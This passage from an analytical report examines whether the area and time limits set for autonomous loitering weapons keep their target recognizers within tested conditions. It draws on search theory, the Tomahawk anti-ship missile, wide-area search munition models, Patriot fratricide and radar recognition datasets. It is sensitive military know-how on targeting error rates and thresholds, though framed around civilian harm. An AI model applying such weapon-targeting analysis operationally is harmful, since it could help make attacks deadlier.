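Suppose there are 190 false targets in the fields, mostly sheds and farm machines, and ten in the village, all vehicles. The recognizer attacks 0.5% of the objects in the fields and 20% of the vehicles in the village, which stand among walls and parked trailers. If the weapon meets each object once, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.95 in the fields and 2 in the village. The overall rate is about 1.5%, so a staff that accepts 2% would approve the order. Yet about two thirds of the expected wrong attacks are in the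 village, and a car parked there is forty times as likely to be attacked as a shed in the fields.

A wood can have the same effect, and crews who want to hide will drive into it. An average over time can also mislead if the last ten minutes of the hour fall at dusk. A staff can guard against both problems by applying its limit to each part of the area and each part of the period. The village then fails, and the commander can draw a no-fire area around it.

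### Fixed, enforced, forecast or merely true

The place fixes some conditions. A salt flat, for example, has no trees, and nobody can change that within the hour. The coordinates and date also fix the height of the sun. Once the commander has drawn the boundary, the only check these conditions need is that the map is right.

People can enforce other test conditions. For example, military police can close the road into the area, or an observer can watch the ground and call the weapon off. This works only while those people stay at their posts, see what is happening and act in time.

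A commander may have a forecast for conditions that nobody controls. If a meteorologist expects clear air until 15:00, the boundary tracks visibility only until 15:00. If the forecast gives a 90% chance of clear air, about one such order in ten will run in haze, and the staff should allow for that when it estimates coverage.

Some conditions are merely true when the commander draws the boundary. For example, there may be no trucks in the area, or the wind may have dropped. The boundary does not track these conditions, even if they last all day, because nothing keeps them true.

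Two squares of pasture, each 1 km across, look identical in a photograph taken at 08:00, and neither has a vehicle in it. One is a firing range that the army fenced years ago, with guards at both gates and a lookout in a tower. The other is unguarded and is empty because nobody has driven through yet that morning. At 10:30 a family in a pickup heads for each. At the range a guard turns the pickup back, and if the driver ignores the guard, the lookout radios the commander. At the unguarded pasture the pickup drives in and nobody reports it to the commander.

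If no pickup comes, both squares stay empty and a weapon in either one harms no civilian. At the unguarded pasture, that result is luck and shouldn't be counted as evidence that the boundary worked. To tell the squares apart, a staff has to ask what would happen if a vehicle did come, which the photograph can't show.

Sometimes a staff can use past observations to forecast what it would otherwise leave to luck. Suppose it has images of the unguarded pasture from thirty mornings, and none shows a vehicle between 08:00 and 10:00. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of a vehicle on a similar morning is probably below 10%. But this estimate doesn't apply to the first morning of an offensive, when people may be fleeing along every track.

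### Two clocks

The time limit in an order restricts how long the weapon is active, but not the age of the information behind the order. If the weapon reaches the unguarded pasture at 10:30 and searches for ten minutes, the commander has set a tight limit but is relying on information that is two and a half hours old.

Search theory puts both periods into one formula. Morse (1977), in *Solution of the Retiring Search Problem*, considers a target that somebody saw at a known point, but that a searcher can start looking for only after a "lost time" *T*₀. The target might be a submarine, a small boat in trouble or a lost child. If it can move in any direction at speeds up to *u*, then after a search of length *t* it may be anywhere in a circle of area

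*A* = π*u*²(*T*₀ + *t*)²

Hohzaki and Washburn (2001), in *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem*, call this the farthest-on circle. The circle is an upper limit on how far a target can travel, and its engine may not be able to take it that far. Hohzaki and Washburn estimate that a typical diesel submarine can sustain 15 knots underwater for only about 2.3 hours before its battery runs out.

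If a patrol aircraft saw a warship half an hour ago, and the ship can do 30 knots, it may now be up to 15 nautical miles away from that point in any direction. The circle it could be in covers about 2,400 km² when the weapon starts searching and about 4,300 km² after ten minutes. If the sighting is two hours old, the same ten-minute time limit ends with a circle of about 45,500 km², which is larger than Denmark.

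The age of the sighting also affects how long a search is worth continuing. A simple version of Morse's model assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle and that the searcher sweeps area at a constant rate. The share of the circle swept is greatest when *t* equals *T*₀, and after that the circle grows faster than the searcher can sweep it. Morse's fuller solution, in which the target is more likely to be near the centre, leads to similar advice, because a search that has lasted as long as the lost time has already achieved at least 80% of its eventual chance of success. A crew that lets a weapon search for longer gains little against the warship, while the weapon continues to meet other vessels. Morse did not consider wrong targets, so the point about other vessels is an inference from the geometry.

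A boundary drawn around the farthest-on circle contains the warship, but it doesn't keep out fishing boats and freighters. The recognizer's test conditions may well have included very few of those.

On land, the same reasoning shows how long the staff can rely on an empty square to stay empty. Suppose the staff's images extend 30 km beyond the boundary and show no vehicles, and vehicles in the region can travel at 60 km/h. Unless some are hidden in barns, no vehicle can enter the square within half an hour of when the images were taken. If the images stop at the boundary, the staff cannot rely on the square staying empty for any length of time, because a truck may be just outside the frame.

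### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy ran into these problems with the anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile, which entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. The Navy already had a shorter-range missile, the Harpoon, which could fly about 60 miles. Holland explains in *Outlaw Shark* that the Harpoon depended on a short flight, so that it arrived before the target had moved far.

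The Tomahawk had a range of over 300 nautical miles, and its longer flight left a larger area of uncertainty around the target. Its developers therefore gave it a search pattern to fly at the end, modeled on the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway. In a test in December 1976, a missile with no link to a controller flew 175 nautical miles, began to search, and flew another 173 before it found the target ship.

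At about 500 knots, a Tomahawk takes half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. If the firing ship's information was half an hour old at launch, a 30-knot target could be anywhere in an area of about 9,700 km² when the missile started searching.

Other ships in the area were at least as much of a worry. Commander Cuccias, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), recalled that during the battle with the *Bismarck*, British warships trained their guns on an American Coast Guard cutter that had come within six miles of the fight, and identified it only at the last moment. Cuccias also listed evasive answers people gave when asked how the Navy would see a target 1,000 miles away, including "We don't need eyes because other shipping shouldn't be there." Nobody was enforcing that condition, and the speaker offered no forecast to support it. Cuccias wanted to send a drone to look before anyone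 fired. It would search a circle whose radius was the initial error in the target's position, 100 miles in the example, plus the distance the target could have covered since.

The Navy's surveillance was too slow and too patchy at first. Hess and Holland's *Before and After Outlaw Shark* describes exercises in the 1970s and early 1980s in which reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive and came at most twice an hour. The sensors also missed some of the ships near the target that might attract the missile instead. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for the US Congress, examined the programme in 1981. Its report, *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, described targeting beyond the horizon as seriously limited and ship identification as especially weak. It also criticized the Navy's testing, which had no specific criteria for success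 and depended heavily on the scenario.

Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post that relies mainly on a book by the naval writer Norman Friedman, reports a 1980s simulation that suggests what this could mean in a battle. Of 139 missiles, 17 hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships, so about one in ten of the missiles that hit anything hit a neutral. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended ship. These numbers are second-hand, and nobody can turn them into a false-attack rate without knowing how many neutral ships were in the simulation.

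The Navy gave up the missile in the 1990s. A 2016 history from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes its short life to targeting problems. The fleet could not then identify ships at several hundred miles, and a fast ship could move a long way during the missile's flight. That is probably only part of the explanation. Hess and Holland describe a later satellite system that reported all surface ships, whether friendly, hostile or neutral, within seconds. By the time the Navy had fully installed the equipment to receive those reports, the Soviet Union was sending far fewer warships out of its home waters, and the Navy had converted most of the missiles to attack targets on land. So the Navy seems to have largely solved the problem of outdated target information just as the Soviet naval threat that the missile was meant to counter receded.

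GAO's *Cruise Missiles* (1995) gives a further reason that concerns a test condition more directly. Navy officials told the auditors that they had reduced the missile's role because it was not well suited to coastal waters, which may be crowded with warships and civilian vessels. Its designers had intended it for the open ocean, where there are usually fewer neutral ships to hit. The missile was no worse than before, but the Navy had turned its attention to coasts, where that condition no longer held.

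### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they substitute one measurement for another. A trial that waits to see which patients die can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour shrinkage or the level of prostate-specific antigen in the blood. Patients with a high antigen level may well die sooner, but a drug that lowers the level won't necessarily lengthen their lives, because it may act on the marker without affecting the disease.

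In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a stricter criterion than correlation. A surrogate must provide a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no association with the true outcome. Roughly, when a trial shows that a drug changes the surrogate, researchers must be justified in concluding that it changes the outcome too.

For an autonomous weapon, the boundary is a surrogate for the conditions inside it, which are what the commander cares about. Suppose that small areas in past orders nearly always lay on open ground, because the commanders who drew small areas also chose them carefully. Small size would then correlate with open ground, but if another commander halved an area of woodland, the smaller area would still be wooded.

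Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that Prentice's criterion is hard for researchers to verify, and that its working version matches the definition only for outcomes with two values, such as dead or alive. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, questions whether meeting the criterion validates a surrogate. Armies are in a weaker position than drug companies here, because a trial can record both the marker and survival in the same patients, while there seems to be no public record that pairs weapons' boundaries with the conditions the weapons met.

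### How much tracking an order needs

A commander could fairly reply that no proxy is perfect. Pilots and gunners also act on old photographs and doubtful forecasts, and an army that waited for complete coverage would never fire. The comparison with pilots is a little generous, since a pilot who finds the square full of refugees can turn round and go home. But the main point is right, and an order does not need complete coverage. How much it needs depends on the false-attack rate that the commander is prepared to accept. Call that rate *L*. Setting the formula for the rate inside the boundary equal to *L* and solving for coverage gives

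*q* = (*e*ₒᵤₜ − *L*) / (*e*ₒᵤₜ − *e*ᵢₙ)

With a tested rate of 1%, the coverage required is as follows.

| Accepted rate *L* | Coverage needed if the rate outside is unknown | Coverage needed if the rate outside is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.0% | 88.9% |
| 3% | 98.0% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 55.6% |

A commander who knows nothing about how the recognizer performs outside its tested range needs an area that matches the trials almost perfectly, but one who has even a rough figure for that performance can accept a good deal of ground outside the range. Extra testing can therefore make up for weak tracking, though no amount of coverage will help if *L* is below the rate the maker originally measured.

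The requirement also differs by condition. Haze may make almost no difference to a radar seeker, in which case an order for a radar-guided weapon can ignore it. If a condition could push the rate above *L* on its own, the commander needs terrain that keeps it constant, people who can enforce it, or a forecast that extends at least to the end of the search.

Suppose the loitering weapon is to search its area from 14:00 to 15:00. The map confirms that the ground is open, and the date confirms that there will be daylight. The meteorologist expects clear air only until 14:40, so the weapon ought to stop searching then. The latest image of the road to the next town is 90 minutes old and does not extend past the boundary, and nobody is guarding the road. The commander can post an observer who can call the weapon off, or get a fresh image that covers more ground. The maker may also have test results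 showing that the rate would stay below *L* even with the road full of traffic. Without any of these, the commander is assuming that the road is still as empty as it was 90 minutes ago.

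## What a smaller area or a shorter time does to the number and the rate of errors

Suppose the road turns out to be busy, and the loitering weapon will meet civilian vehicles all over its area. The commander can still make the area smaller or the search shorter. Either change may well reduce the number of civilians the weapon attacks, but it won't necessarily make any given attack more likely to hit an armoured vehicle.

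Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out much of the relevant arithmetic in the years up to 2007. The American services were then developing "wide area search munitions", small aircraft that would look for ground targets and dive into whatever they recognized. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes one called LAM, which weighed about 100 pounds and was supposed to cruise for 45 minutes with a laser radar. Planners had traditionally rated munitions by their chance of destroying a target. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) explains that this was no longer enough because a munition that has to search may attack the wrong object first.

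### From density to expected attacks

A munition that flies straight searches a strip of ground. Rosario gives its area as

*A* = *wvt*

where *w* is the swath width (how wide a strip the sensor covers), *v* the speed and *t* the time. The formula assumes that the munition never searches the same ground twice. At 100 km/h with a swath of 0.5 km, the loitering weapon sweeps 50 km² in an hour, half of its 10 km by 10 km area.

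The engineers assume that false targets are scattered at random with an average density α (a Poisson field). The chance of meeting exactly *k* of them in a search area *A* is then e^(−λ) λ^*k*/*k*!, where λ = α*A* is the expected number. With two civilian vehicles per km² and a search area of 50 km², λ is 100, and the weapon will usually meet between 80 and 120 vehicles.

What happens at each encounter depends on the recognizer's "confusion matrix", a table of its right and wrong answers. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, write *P*_TR for the chance that it correctly reports a real target and *P*_FTR for the chance that it correctly reports a false one. The false-attack rate is therefore 1 − *P*_FTR. If the loitering weapon's recognizer detects 90% of armoured vehicles and has a false-attack rate of 1%, then

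expected false attacks = α · *wvT* · (1 − *P*_FTR) = 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1

where *T* is the length of the whole search. With β for the density of real targets, here 0.1 per km²,

expected correct attacks = β · *wvT* · *P*_TR = 0.1 × 50 × 0.9 = 4.5

These figures assume that the commander has enough munitions for another to take over whenever one dives. In *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, Kish (2005) writes the same two quantities as integrals over the flight, so that density, speed and the recognizer's threshold can vary along the way.

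*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) multiplies the density by the false-attack rate to get the number of false attacks per km², which is 0.02 in this example. The paper uses α for this product and η for the density. In a search of 50 km² for a single target, the chance of success began to fall rapidly once the number of false attacks per km² passed 0.01. Jacques adds that earlier analyses had found this number to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed.

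### The wrong share

The wrong share is the proportion of all attacks that fall on false targets. Here it is 1 in 5.5, or 18%. In symbols,

wrong share = (1 − *P*_FTR)α / [(1 − *P*_FTR)α + *P*_TR β]

The swept area *wvT* multiplies both kinds of attack, so it cancels. Speed, swath and time all drop out of the formula.

Statisticians call this quantity the false discovery rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, a 2025 paper on screening populations for rare suspects, compares the expected number of innocent people flagged with the expected number of real suspects flagged. A flag is much less reliable once the two numbers are comparable, and nearly worthless when the first is far larger. Screening half as many people doesn't make a flag more reliable if suspects are just as rare among them.

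The table changes one thing at a time in the running example.

| Change | Expected false attacks | Expected correct attacks | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 2.25 | 18% |
| Half the area, same flight | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Twice the civilian traffic | 2 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Half as many armoured vehicles | 1 | 2.25 | 31% |
| False-attack rate of 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 69% |

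Halving the search time benefits the people in the area by lowering the chance of at least one false attack from 63% to 39%. But each attack is still as likely to be a mistake. A commander who needs to destroy four or five armoured vehicles will also have to order a second half-hour search, which brings the expected number of false attacks back to one.

Halving the area changes nothing in the table because the weapon would have swept only 50 of the 100 km². If the commander cuts the area to 25 km², the weapon runs out of unsearched ground after half an hour. It can then stop, which has the same effect as halving the time, or search the ground again. Designers have a reason to make it search again. *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment* (2025) simulates a drone that sometimes raises false alarms, and the results suggest that one pass is not enough because a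 moving object can move into ground the drone has already searched.

A second pass over the same area can raise the share of attacks that are wrong. Suppose the weapon judges each vehicle afresh every time. Two passes over 25 km² give each of the 50 civilian vehicles there a 2% chance of being attacked, so the expected number of false attacks is still about one. But the area holds only 2.5 armoured vehicles on average, and the first pass attacks most of them, so the wrong share rises from 18% to 29%. If the recognizer gives the same answer about the same vehicle each time, the second pass adds no attacks and the share stays at 18%. A real recognizer probably falls between these two cases.

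Staffs often have to guess the density of false targets. Rosario advises them to guess high, because the real chance of a false attack will then be lower than the one they planned for.

### When one attack ends the search

The loitering weapon has one warhead, so a crew that launches only one weapon gets at most one attack. For random fields of both real and false targets, Kish and colleagues derive the chance that the attack hits a real target:

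*P*_TA = *P*_TR β / [(1 − *P*_FTR)α + *P*_TR β] × {1 − e^(−[(1 − *P*_FTR)α + *P*_TR β]*wvT*)}

The chance that it hits a false one is

*P*_FTA = 1 − *P*_TA − e^(−[(1 − *P*_FTR)α + *P*_TR β]*wvT*)

In the running example, a weapon that searches for an hour hits an armoured vehicle with probability 81.5% and a civilian one with probability 18.1%, and finds nothing to attack 0.4% of the time. With a half-hour limit, the figures are 76.6%, 17.0% and 6.4%. Halving the time barely reduces even the total harm, because the weapon attacks something after about 11 minutes on average. To halve the chance of a false attack, the commander would have to cut the search to about seven and a half minutes.

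A shorter search can even increase the share of attacks that are false. Suppose there is exactly one armoured vehicle, equally likely to be anywhere in the 50 km² that the weapon will sweep. By Kish and colleagues' equations for this case, a full sweep ends in a correct attack 57% of the time and a false one 39% of the time, so 41% of attacks are false. If the weapon stops halfway, the figures are 35% and 31%, and 47% of attacks are false. As the weapon clears ground without finding its target, the target becomes more likely to be in the ground that remains, so an attack in the second half of the search is more likely to be correct than one in the first.

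### Thresholds that change near the deadline

So far the recognizer's threshold has stayed the same throughout the flight. Kish and colleagues also ask how a munition should vary it. They link the two error rates with an assumed curve,

1 − *P*_FTR = *P*_TR / [(1 − *c*)*P*_TR + *c*]

where a higher *c* means a better recognizer. For their examples they set *c* at 100. At 90% detection, that recognizer has a false-attack rate of 8.3%, and in the running example its wrong share would be 65%. With a stricter threshold that detects only half the armoured vehicles, the false-attack rate drops to 1% and the wrong share to 28%. A commander who can accept more missed targets therefore has a way to lower the wrong share that doesn't involve the boundary at all.

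The deadline matters because a munition that reaches the end of its flight without attacking is wasted. If designers care only about hitting a real target, they do best to loosen the threshold for attack as time runs out, until the munition attacks everything it meets. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. With this tactic, a time limit would itself cause a burst of errors in the last minutes. A cap on the chance of a false attack makes the threshold vary less, and a tight enough cap makes it nearly constant. When targets and false targets were scattered evenly, the changing threshold improved the chance of a correct attack by at most 3.6% over the best fixed one, so a buyer could insist on a fixed threshold and lose few correct attacks.

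### When a smaller area does lower the wrong share

Reducing the swept area leaves the share of attacks that are wrong unchanged only if the ground left out resembles the ground kept in. Suppose that 10 of the 50 km² run along a highway with eight civilian vehicles per km², and the other 40 are farmland with 0.5 per km². Suppose also that the armoured vehicles are spread evenly. The average is still two civilian vehicles per km². If the commander leaves out the highway, the expected false attacks fall from 1 to 0.2 and the expected correct attacks from 4.5 to 3.6, so the share that are wrong drops from 18% to 5%. Cutting a fifth of the area at random would have left that share at 18%, and confining the weapon to the highway would have raised it to 47%.

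The type of ground can also affect how well the recognizer performs. *Environmental Information Improves Robotic Search Performance* (2016), which deals with underwater robots, uses invented figures for three kinds of environment. In the worst, a robot detects 65% of objects and has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in each square it searches. In the best, the figures are 95% and 5%. Where differences are that large, leaving out the worst ground raises the detection rate and lowers the false alarm rate.

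Kish also considers an alternative that leaves areas with many false targets in the search area. Planners have a map of false-target densities, and the munition uses a strict threshold where false targets are dense and a looser one where they are sparse. In the hypothetical case, a commander wants a better than 50% chance of attacking the one real target and a less than 30% chance of attacking anything else. No schedule of thresholds achieves both, even with five warheads. The commander has to accept a higher risk or a lower chance of success, or find better information.

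Knowing the target's position more precisely can justify searching a much smaller area. Kish and colleagues model a target whose reported position has a standard error of half a kilometre in each direction, among five false targets per km². With the running example's recognizer and enough munitions, searching out to 5 km from the reported position gives a wrong share of 81%. Searching out to only 1 km cuts the wrong share to 17% and lowers the chance of a correct attack only from 90% to 78%, because the ring between 1 km and 5 km holds nearly all the false targets and is unlikely to contain the real one. However, the targets in this model stay still, so the search area doesn't have to grow as the sighting gets older.

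### Errors that share a cause

Real traffic bunches at junctions and behind tractors. Rosario defends the assumption that false targets are scattered randomly by arguing that a munition has no information about when it will meet the next one. The pattern hardly affects the expected number of false attacks. A hundred vehicles in the swept strip give one expected false attack whether they are scattered or in a convoy.

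Later search models make similar simplifications. *Intermittent Information-Driven Search for Underwater Targets* (2019) again assumes that false detections are spread evenly and at random. *Mobile Target Search with Imperfect Perception* (2026) updates each square of its grid separately, partly to keep the calculation manageable.

In a comparison by Jacques, simulations and formulas for the search munitions differed by at most 5.5%. But a simulation that draws each outcome from the same confusion matrix as the formulas mainly checks the algebra, so it is weak evidence about how a recognizer's mistakes are distributed in the field.

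Jacques calls the assumption of independent errors "not strictly valid" and gives an example with three types of false target. Munitions attack these types 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and the types make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the false targets, so the average error rate is 10%. If one munition mistakes an object for a target, the object is probably one of the more confusing types, and a second munition that meets it will make the same mistake 14.5% of the time. Jacques recommends sending munitions along offset paths or from different directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

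A cause that affects a whole search has a much larger effect. Suppose, as another invented example, that the loitering weapon's false-attack rate is 0.2% on nine days in ten and 8.2% on the tenth because of the light. The average rate is still 1%, and over many missions the expected number of false attacks per hour is still one. But on the bad day the expected number is 8.2, and 65% of attacks are wrong. Across all days, the chance of five or more false attacks in an hour is about 9%, compared with about 0.4% if errors were independent.

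The Patriot air-defence system offers a rare measurement of the wrong share in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged 11 objects. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. All three crew members of the two aircraft died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the rate as 18%. This matches the running example only by coincidence, and with so few engagements the long-run share could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

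The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. If each flight counts as one encounter, the two false attacks amount to a rate of about one in 20,000. Both times, Patriot classified an aircraft as a missile, and Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed problems of this kind. Patriot has a human crew and doesn't fly around looking for targets, so the comparison with a loitering weapon is loose. But the same arithmetic applies to any system that encounters far more false targets than real ones.

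Clustered errors strengthen the case for short searches. When errors share a cause, a false attack in the first ten minutes is a sign that more are likely in the next fifty, which it would not be if errors were independent. Suppose the commander splits the hour into six ten-minute searches, has someone check what the weapons hit after each one, and stops after the first search that includes a false attack. On the bad day, the expected number of false attacks falls from 8.2 to about 1.8. This reduction depends on the checks, so the commander needs someone who can see the wreckage and report back before the next launch.

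## Terrain, clutter, weather and light inside a boundary

A boundary controls terrain better than any other condition that affects a recognizer, because trees and buildings do not move during the search. If the recognizer makes most of its mistakes among them, a commander can prevent most of those mistakes by drawing the boundary around open fields only.

For a boundary to keep a weapon within its recognizer's tested conditions, the area inside must contain only the kind of ground on which the maker tested the recognizer, and the commander must be able to identify that kind of ground on a map. Experiments with radar images suggest that both requirements are hard to meet.

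### Forty vehicles on five kinds of ground

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection of radar images of vehicles, which comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. A drone with a synthetic aperture radar imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and heavy trucks, in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on bare soil and on sandstone. It imaged only 11 of the types in the woodland and on the bare soil. The collection has 194,324 images, or about 97,000 if two versions of the same image count as one.

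The networks have to identify the type of vehicle. In the standard test, Liu and colleagues trained each network on 70% of the images, drawn at random from all five settings, and tested it on the rest. The best network, SARATR-X, identified 96.4% of the vehicles correctly. In a harder test, they trained the networks only on sandstone and bare soil, then tested them in the other three settings. SARATR-X scored 19.5% overall and 2.7% in the woodland, about the same as random guessing among 40 types.

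The table gives the percentage of vehicles that five of the ten networks named correctly.

| Network | Trained on all five settings | New ground, combined | City | Factory | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 4.2 |
| HDANet | 89.1 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| LDSF | 88.2 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 26.3 |
| ViT | 76.4 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 2.0 |

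The two networks that scored best on familiar terrain ranked fifth and seventh of the ten on new terrain. HDANet, which scored best on new terrain, also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. A buyer who compared only the standard scores would not have chosen HDANet.

A building or tall tree between the radar and a vehicle can hide the vehicle in its radar shadow. Radar sorts echoes by distance, so if a treetop and a car are equally far from the antenna, their echoes land on the same spot in the image, an effect called layover. Dense trees weaken the vehicle's echo and add strong echoes of their own.

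The 96.4% is probably inflated, because a random split puts nearly identical views of the same vehicle into both training and test sets. The woodland scores depend heavily on how researchers train the network. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained another version of ConvNeXt on the same two settings and got 20.0% in the woodland, against the 4.2% in the table. But Shaya's network still classified only 22.8% of images from new ground correctly overall, compared with 96.8% of held-out images from the ground it was trained on.

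In other respects the test was easier than a real town or forest. Liu and colleagues left out vehicles too hidden by trees or buildings to label, and they spaced the vehicles apart, so the test had no full car parks.

These results show that a network can lose most of its accuracy when only the ground changes, with the same radar and the same types of vehicle. As with MSTAR, the scores are for naming vehicles and are not false-attack rates. The collection contains no military vehicles, so it can't show how often a network would mistake a truck for a tank.

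A single map square can easily contain all five settings. The smallest standard square for a kill box covers about 75 km² in southern Iraq, enough for a town with a factory, a wood and a good deal of open ground. Suppose half the vehicles a weapon encounters there are on open ground, 40% are in the town and 10% are in the wood. At the rates Shaya measured, the weapon's network would identify 59% of them correctly, compared with 97% in trials on open ground alone.

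### What a network learns from the grass

The backgrounds in the MSTAR images help reveal the type of vehicle. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these borders alone named the missing vehicle's type correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten types.

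This probably happens because the collectors parked each vehicle in one place and imaged it there from several angles. Training and test images of a tank would then show the same patch of grass, and a network could learn to recognize the grass. Collection details are not public, so this explanation is partly a guess, but researchers have known about the effect since at least 2004. In one experiment that Shaya cites, removing the background cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, while hiding the vehicle cut it to 27%.

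Removing the shortcut is difficult. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reports that randomly changing the background's brightness relative to the vehicle made networks rely on the background less. Large networks still learned it, apparently from its texture, which the brightness changes left intact. Other researchers crop the image around the vehicle. According to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, the cropped images may still contain some ground, and because researchers crop to different sizes, their results are hard to compare.

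Newer and more varied data have the same problem. Shaya's network chose the correct vehicle type out of 40 in 63.3% of ATRNet-STAR images with the vehicle blacked out, 25 times the rate for guessing. The position of the blacked-out square helped very little, since a network given only that position scored 5.2%. SARATR-X, pretrained by other researchers on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more and scored 67.5%.

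On new ground, the background made Shaya's network less accurate. It got 22.8% right with whole images and 30.8% with only the square around the vehicle. On familiar ground, removing the background lowered its accuracy only from 90.8% to 87.3%. A maker could therefore reduce the dependence on the test site with little loss of accuracy there. But 30.8% is still poor, presumably because trees and buildings also alter the part of the image that contains the vehicle.

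These shortcuts make it harder for a commander to match an area to the maker's trials. The trials may have taken place on "open grassland", and the map may show open grassland inside the boundary, but the network may have learned the texture of one meadow. Wiesbrock's rule of dividing a class until samples from it fail at the same rate would then require classes much narrower than "grassland". Shaya recommends that researchers accompany every accuracy figure with the scores for the background alone and the vehicle alone, and a buyer could ask a maker for the same two numbers.

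### Slopes and headings

The shape of the ground also matters because it affects the angle from which the sensor views a vehicle. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images at some depression angles and tested them at others, keeping the total number of training images constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

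A crew can choose the weapon's height, but the viewing angle still changes during the flight. From 500 m up, the loitering weapon looks down at 14° on a vehicle 2 km away and at 45° on one 500 m away. Slopes also change the view, so a vehicle parked on a hillside that tilts 15° towards the sensor looks roughly as it would from 15° higher over flat ground. Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy recognizers lose on real hillsides, so applying Shaya's figures there is an inference, but a commander can at least read the slopes off a contour map.

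A vehicle's heading is harder to predict. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on vehicles seen at headings within one 60° arc and tested them on the other 300°, the best network scored 29.0%. A boundary doesn't restrict headings unless vehicles inside it have only one road to follow, as in a well-chosen engagement area. Changing the radar's frequency band lowered scores much less, and the best network still scored 89.2%.

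### False alarms per square kilometre

The tests above measure how well a network identifies vehicles that are certainly present. A weapon also passes over large areas with no targets, where other things may resemble one. In the 1990s, Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured how often this happened. In its three-stage system, a detector picked out bright spots in the radar image, a discriminator rejected those with the wrong size or texture, and a classifier compared the rest with stored images of tanks and howitzers.

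Novak, Halversen and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance of a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, ran this system on 56 km² of mixed country around Stockbridge, New York, and on 18 km² around Ayer, Massachusetts, that was almost entirely buildings, roads and railways. At the settings they used, the complete system detected 90% of the test targets, which were under camouflage nets.

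| After this stage | Stockbridge, false alarms | Stockbridge, per km² | Ayer, false alarms | Ayer, per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 3,457 | 62 | 4,133 | 230 |
| Discriminator | 709 | 13 | 1,019 | 57 |
| Classifier | 6 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.17 |

Built-up ground produced nearly four times as many false alarms per square kilometre at the first stage. By the last stage the difference had almost gone, and with only nine false alarms left in total, the remaining difference could easily be chance. The engineers had also tuned the discriminator for Stockbridge and used the same settings at Ayer. So this is fairly good evidence that a recognizer can cope with unfamiliar ground, contrary to what ATRNet-STAR suggests.

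The difference probably comes from both the design and the task. Lincoln's classifier masked out most of the ground around each object, so it had little background to learn from, and it could reject anything that matched none of its stored images. The networks in ATRNet-STAR had to give every object one of 40 names. All the tanks and howitzers in Lincoln's tests stood at Stockbridge, so the data from the town of Ayer don't measure how many targets the system would miss among buildings.

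The sensor affected false alarms more than the terrain did. Those results came from a radar that sent and received both horizontal and vertical polarizations. When the engineers used only the horizontal signal, false alarms at Stockbridge rose from 6 to 229, or about four per km². Nearly two thirds of them came from natural features such as trees, and the rest from man-made objects. A boundary drawn to avoid buildings would still have contained most of them.

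Lincoln's other studies found similar false-alarm rates. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, reported about 0.3 false alarms per km² for an earlier version of the system, in a test on only 5 km². Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, found that a later version detected 80% of targets while producing about 0.1 false alarms per km² over 30 km² in Alabama.

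In that system, human analysts reviewed the results, so a false alarm took up a few seconds of their time. If the loitering weapon produced 0.1 false alarms per km² and attacked each one, it would make five wrong attacks in the 50 km² it sweeps in an hour. That false-alarm rate is also ten times the rate at which a search munition's chance of success began to fall rapidly in Jacques's analysis. These systems are thirty years old, and current ones may do much better, but comparable measurements for current weapons are not public.

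### Training on more kinds of ground

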